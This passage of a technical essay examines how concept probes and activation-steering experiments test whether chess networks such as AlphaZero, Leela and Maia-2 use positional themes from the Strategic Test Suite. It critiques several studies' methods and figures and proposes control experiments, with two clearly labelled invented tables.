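- a Black bishop on an outpost
- a weak Black queen
- a White king on a side of the board without pawns
- a White rook on a file with no White pawn

Only the rook comes close to an STS theme. The other three are more like terms in an engine's hand-written evaluation, so the diagrams may come from a different set of concepts.

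### Lower accuracy in the late layers

On Chess960, the accuracy of the concept vector for pawn play in the center falls from 75 percent at layer 2 to below 50 percent at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues say that the network "loses track" of the concept. In AlphaZero, probes for threats and for the difference in piece counts are also most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either discard the information after using it or encode it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

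Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated the second possibility in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, and they probed those numbers for whether White has a queen and whether the queen is on d1. A simple probe got worse at both as the network trained. The information was still there, because the network could reconstruct the position almost perfectly from the same numbers, and a probe with several layers found both facts much more reliably.

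A late layer of the transformer may have turned "the knight on d5 is safe from pawns" into part of its estimate of the move's value. The outpost would then have influenced the choice of move even though the probe no longer detects it. The activations would look much the same if the outpost had played no part in the choice.

Comparing layers 2 and 15 of the same transformer can't test the broader claim that stronger play makes a network less human, because the transformer has only one playing strength. McGrath and colleagues compared stages of AlphaZero's training as it grew stronger, and found that many human concepts became easier to predict.

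### Whether accurate probes find important concepts

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested whether probe accuracy shows how much a concept matters to a network's play. They trained versions of the Stockfish 15.1 network, each without any positions that contained a certain concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against the regular network, and they used its Elo loss to measure the concept's importance.

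| Concept removed from training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was invented to be irrelevant, and its Elo loss is within the margin of error. Probe accuracy in the regular network correlated with importance at 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the kind of probe. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much. With only six concepts, the correlation is uncertain, and the 95 percent interval around 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96.

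For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the restricted network as on the regular one. A probe could detect positions where only one side had a knight pair, even in a network that had never trained on such a position. The probe presumably used information about where the knights are, which the network needs anyway. Similarly, an accurate probe for outposts could rely on information about pawns and knights that the network tracks for other reasons.

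The drop in the probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from the training was a better guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.83 for the simple probe and 0.92 for a neural network probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network hardly changed the correlation, so Pálsson and Björnsson found that baseline unhelpful for ranking concepts by importance. It can still show whether training made a theme easier to detect, which is the question for the STS themes.

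Their method would be hard to apply to those themes because it requires retraining the network, and a programmer would need a rule to remove every outpost position from the training data. Removing them would also remove much of what the network learns about central knights and pawn chains, so some of the lost Elo would be unrelated to outposts.

### Probes and moves on the same positions

Lomasov and colleagues must have had the transformer's chosen move in each STS position, because they recorded the activations for it, but they don't report how many of those moves earn points. Without these scores, readers can't check whether the transformer plays better on themes that probes detect more accurately, or whether it misses the credited move more often when the probe misses the theme.

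Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) show in *Playing Dumb* that probe accuracy can stay nearly constant while a network's choice of moves improves greatly. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play, and selected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts, all labelled by rules, were about 96 percent accurate at every setting, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 points. On the same kind of positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 percent for ratings below 1200 to 89.4 percent for 1800 to 1999.

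The researchers chose positions where the moves change with the rating, so a large gap in play was certain. The probes' stability is also less surprising than it looks, since all 172 labels depend only on the board, which doesn't change with the rating. The researchers then tested whether the activations at the low settings contained enough information for better play. They retrained only the last step, which turns the final activations into moves. With a separate version of that step for each concept, the share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 82.8 percent. Training the step only on activations from the highest setting still gave 80 percent. The activations therefore already contained the information needed for better moves, and the weak play came mostly from how the network used them.

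Unlike the transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed, Maia-2 has a rating setting designed to make it play worse. The result still rules out estimating the transformer's STS score from its probe accuracy. The 172 concepts are also facts about the current board, such as a threat to a piece. Much of the STS tests long-term positional judgments, which Jiao and colleagues leave for future work because a rule applied to the current board can't label them reliably.

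## Changing a network's activations and watching its moves

Maia-2's probes stayed accurate while its moves changed, so a probe can find information that a network hardly uses when it chooses a move. An intervention tests directly whether the network uses that information. The researcher keeps the board the same, changes the activations at one layer, runs the later layers, and checks whether the network prefers a different move.

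If a researcher pushes the activations towards "outpost", a network whose policy depends on outposts starts moving its knight to d5 more often, while a network that carries the information without using it plays as before. The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could not have distinguished these networks. An intervention can show that a network uses information, which is the second sense of "represent", but the researcher still has to find out what the information is about.

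In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues mainly wanted to find new chess ideas in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They changed the network's activations using the STS to check that their method worked on ideas people already had.

### A vector from a better and a worse line

They used 14 of the 15 themes, leaving out center control because its data had an irregular format. For each of a theme's 100 positions, they ran AlphaZero's search and kept two lines of play, each up to five half-moves long. The first was the line the search preferred. The second was the most visited line with a value at least 0.2 lower and a visit count that differed by at least 10 percent. Values run from −1 to +1, so a gap of 0.2 is 10 percentage points of expected result. They did not use the answer key in this step.

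Write z⁺ₜ for the activations at step t of the better line and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the worse line. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t in every position

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If a layer's two activations were (3, 1) in the better line and (1, 2) in the worse one, the vector (1, 0) would satisfy the inequality because 3 is more than 1, but (0, 1) would not because 1 is less than 2.

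The solution is a vector of zeros unless the researchers also required a minimum gap, which they don't mention. The formula that Lomasov and colleagues printed has the same problem.

Layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into policy and value, has 16,384 activations, while 80 positions with five steps each give only 400 inequalities. The meaningful test, as with any probe, is therefore whether the inequalities also hold in positions left out of the calculation.

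| Layer | Where it is | Activations | Inequalities hold on left-out positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | last shared layer | 16,384 | 92% |
| 20 | value output | 64 | 92% |
| 21 | value output | 256 | 92% |
| 23 | policy output | 16,384 | 90% |

These figures are high, since a random vector would satisfy a single inequality about half the time. The method also came close to its full accuracy with only 10 or 25 positions per theme.

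The appendix breaks the results down by theme. In layer 19, the inequalities held on 100 percent of the left-out positions for 12 themes, and on 90 percent for simplification and for offering a simplification. In layer 23, they held on 80 percent for offering a simplification, on 90 percent each for undermining, knight outposts and simplification, and on 100 percent for the other ten themes.

The appendix figures are too high to match the averages in the main text. Even if every one of them had been rounded up as much as possible, the average for layer 19 would be at least 93.6 percent, but the main text reports 92. The two tables probably come from different runs, since the main text describes holding out 20 percent of the positions and the appendix 10 percent. If each theme had only ten held-out positions, a single position would change a theme's figure by 10 percentage points, and the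 differences between themes would mean very little.

### Pushing the activations

Schut and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. They took the activations z for a test position and replaced them with

z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activations to replace. The number β sets how long the added vector is compared with the original activations. They did this in layers 18 and 19, before the network splits, and in layer 23, in the policy output.

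Suppose z = (3, 4), which has length 5, v = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. With β = 1, the new activations are (1.5, 2) + (2.5, 0) = (4, 2), so they contain much more of whatever v represents. With β = 0.01, which Schut and colleagues chose, they are (1.5, 2) + (0.025, 0) = (1.525, 2). These activations are about half as long as the originals and point in almost the same direction.

After each change, they took the policy's most probable move, without search, and counted the theme's positions where that move was in the solution set. They report the relative gain (Ã − A) / A, where A is the count without amplification and Ã the count with it, so a rise from 60 positions to 63 would be a gain of 5 percent. They plot these gains against α but don't state their values in the text. They conclude that amplification can improve AlphaZero's play on a theme's positions, and that vectors whose inequalities held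 more often on left-out positions gave larger gains.

The only scores they print come from the table they used to choose β, which covers two randomly chosen themes in layer 23.

| β | Credited moves after amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.42% |
| 0.025 | 59.33% |
| 0.1 | 58.58% |
| 0.5 | 53.92% |
| 1.0 | 47.75% |
| 2.0 | 40.33% |

The 59 percent is AlphaZero's score after amplification, and the table gives no score for the unmodified network. All of these percentages fit counts out of 1,200, which would be two themes of 100 positions at six values of α. If so, the score for 0.01 was one position higher than the score for 0.025.

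Pushing AlphaZero's activations harder along the theme's vector made it find fewer credited moves. Any large disturbance can damage a network's play, so this doesn't refute the claim that AlphaZero uses the theme. But the best results came from a push so small that two simpler explanations need checking.

Shrinking the activations could change a move by itself. Networks like AlphaZero's normally add constants to the activations in later layers, and these constants have more influence when the activations are smaller. A run with β = 0 would measure this effect. A small push in any direction might also change some close decisions, and in a theme's positions some of the new moves will be ones that earn credit. A run with random vectors of the same length would measure that effect. Schut and colleagues report neither run for the STS, although they used random vectors as a comparison in another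 part of the study.

The formula for A sums over a theme's positions, and the researchers don't mention excluding the ones they used to find the vector. If they included those positions, part of the gain could come from activations that the method had already fitted. Also, if the solution set contains every credited move, switching from an uncredited move to one worth a single point counts as much as switching to the top-scored move.

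The most encouraging result is that better vectors gave larger gains, since shrinking alone wouldn't obviously produce that link. Schut and colleagues take it as a sign that a vector's accuracy on left-out positions measures how well it captures the theme. But according to the appendix, only two themes fell short of 100 percent in layer 19, and both are about exchanges. The comparison between good and poor vectors is therefore largely a comparison between the exchange themes and the rest, and the exchange themes may respond less to amplification for some other reason.

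### Outpost or good continuation

Both lines in a pair start from the same position. In position 71 of the outpost theme, for example, d5 is an outpost before either line begins. The pair therefore provides no information for the vector about whether a position has an outpost. At most, it provides information about what better lines have that worse lines lack.

The lines in a pair may differ by a knight on d5, but they also differ in expected result, because the researchers only accepted pairs whose values differed by at least 0.2. All 14 vectors could therefore point in roughly the same direction and represent something like "this line is going well". Amplifying any of them might then improve AlphaZero's moves a little in any position. Lomasov and colleagues, by contrast, looked for vectors that separate positions with a theme from positions without it. Their labels have problems too, but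 their method at least compares positions by theme.

In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge part of this, writing that there may be many conceptual explanations for why AlphaZero chooses one line over another. They leave the tests on human-labelled concepts to the supplement.

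Some of the 2023 results fit the "going well" explanation. The inequalities held as often in layers 20 and 21 as in layer 19, although layers 20 and 21 feed only the value output and layer 20 has just 64 activations. A layer used only to estimate the result should distinguish good lines from bad ones whatever the theme, but it is less clear why it should distinguish 14 strategic themes. The small number of examples needed also fits a simple property common to all the positions, although a well-represented theme could be just as easy to find.

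This explanation could be weak because AlphaZero's network processes each position from the point of view of the side to move. A line that is good for White therefore has a high value on White's turns and a low one on Black's, and a vector that tracked only value would break the inequality at every other step. Schut and colleagues use every step for some concepts and every second step for others. They don't say which they used for the STS, though the printed formula covers every step. If they used every step, value alone can't explain the 92 percent. The vector would have to track a property that is the same from both sides, such as the number of pieces left on the board. In the exchange themes, that number could separate many of the pairs by itself.

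The question also matters for the rest of their study, because they used the STS vectors, along with vectors for terms in Stockfish's evaluation, to describe the new concepts they found in AlphaZero. One new concept was strongly linked to recapturing, and they suggest that its plans may involve winning material back. If the recapturing vector stands for something more general, a reader learns little about the new concept from that link. Before building these links, they removed 580 of their 1,371 concepts because they correlated with another at above 0.99. Vectors with different names can therefore clearly duplicate each other, but the removed concepts aren't listed, so this doesn't show that the STS vectors do.

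### Every vector on every theme

Amplifying each theme's vector on the positions of all 14 themes would settle the question. The results form a 14 by 14 table, with a row for each vector and a column for each theme's positions. If the vectors stand for themes, the gains should appear on the diagonal, where the vector and the positions belong to the same theme, and the other 182 cells should be near zero.

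The two tables below cover three themes, and all their numbers are invented. Each cell gives the change in the number of credited moves out of 100. The first table would support the claim that the vectors represent themes.

| Vector amplified (invented) | Outpost positions | Open-file positions | Undermining positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts | +6 | 0 | −1 |
| Open files | +1 | +5 | 0 |
| Undermining | 0 | −1 | +7 |

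The second would not.

| Vector amplified (invented) | Outpost positions | Open-file positions | Undermining positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts | +6 | +5 | +6 |
| Open files | +5 | +5 | +7 |
| Undermining | +6 | +4 | +7 |

The two tables have the same diagonal, with an average gain of 6. Schut and colleagues measured only the diagonal, so their result is consistent with either table. The off-diagonal average is about −0.2 in the first table and 5.5 in the second.

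Single cells of the table would be too noisy to interpret. Suppose amplification turns nine misses into credited moves and three credited moves into misses, for a net gain of 6. Twelve coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15 percent of the time. A better test uses the whole table. The researcher pairs the 14 vectors with the 14 themes at random, averages the 14 gains, and repeats this a thousand times. If the true pairing has a higher average than 95 percent of the random ones, the gains probably depend on the theme.

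Once the vectors exist, the test needs 14 × 1,400 = 19,600 runs of the network for each setting of α, which would take about a quarter of a second on a machine that evaluates 80 thousand positions per second.

The real table shouldn't have zeros everywhere off the diagonal, because some themes are related. Amplifying simplification should raise the score on offering a simplification and probably lower it on avoiding pointless exchanges. That drop would be good evidence that the vector represents simplification, since a vector for "going well" would not be expected to make AlphaZero exchange pieces pointlessly. The researcher should write down such predictions before running the test.

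Even if each vector raised the score only on its own theme, it might represent a type of move rather than a positional idea. All 100 top-scored moves in the outpost theme are knight moves, so a vector that made knight moves more likely would raise that theme's score and do little for the others. The same applies to king activity, where every answer is a king move. The four pawn themes offer a partial check, because a vector for "push a pawn" should help on all four. For outposts, the researcher would need contrast positions, such as ones where a knight can move to d5 but Black can chase it away with a pawn. If amplifying the vector also makes AlphaZero play the knight to d5 there, the vector represents something broader than an outpost.

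Neither the main text nor the appendix of the 2023 preprint has such a table. In the closest test, Schut and colleagues taught an early version of AlphaZero's network to copy the finished one on positions that illustrate a single concept. For two concepts, they measured how much this student improved on five related and five unrelated concepts, then subtracted the improvement of a student trained on random positions. The gains were significantly larger on the related concepts. This is the right kind of comparison, and it shows that practice on one concept can help more with some concepts than with others. But because the test retrains the network, it can't show that the finished AlphaZero uses a particular vector when it chooses a move.

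### Later interventions

Two later studies include controls that the STS experiment lacked, though neither uses the STS.

Sandmann and colleagues intervened on the Leela network that finds the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. They suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they took terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and computed the average change in each term that the policy's moves would cause. They then used positions from ordinary play to find the direction in the activations that changes this average fastest.

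They tried several lengths for the vector added to the network's activations, chose the best on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The largest effect came from reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13 of 15, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. At the best setting, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The added vector was half as long as an average activation vector, while the one Schut and colleagues added was at most one percent as long.

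Sandmann and colleagues also ran 50 random vectors through the same procedure. For three of the four safety-related terms they focused on, the push improved the network's score at every layer, and by much more than the random vectors did, so the gain doesn't come only from disturbing the network. But other Stockfish terms also beat the random vectors, by smaller amounts, so the gain isn't entirely specific to safety. The puzzles are also tactical, and many of their answers are sacrifices, so a network that gives less weight to threats should solve more of them. The same push might well lower the score on STS positions.

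Jiao and colleagues used a dictionary to break Maia-2's activations down into simpler features, then strengthened features associated with a concept. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 percent. Probes for the concepts were about as accurate after the change as before, so the intervention changed how much the network used its information about them.

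They also came closest to the 14 by 14 table. They retrained the last step of Maia-2 separately for each concept, and a version trained for one concept lost much of its gain on positions that involved another. A general improvement in play would have carried over, so at least part of what each version learned was specific to its concept. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for STS themes, which are harder to label and have only 100 positions each.
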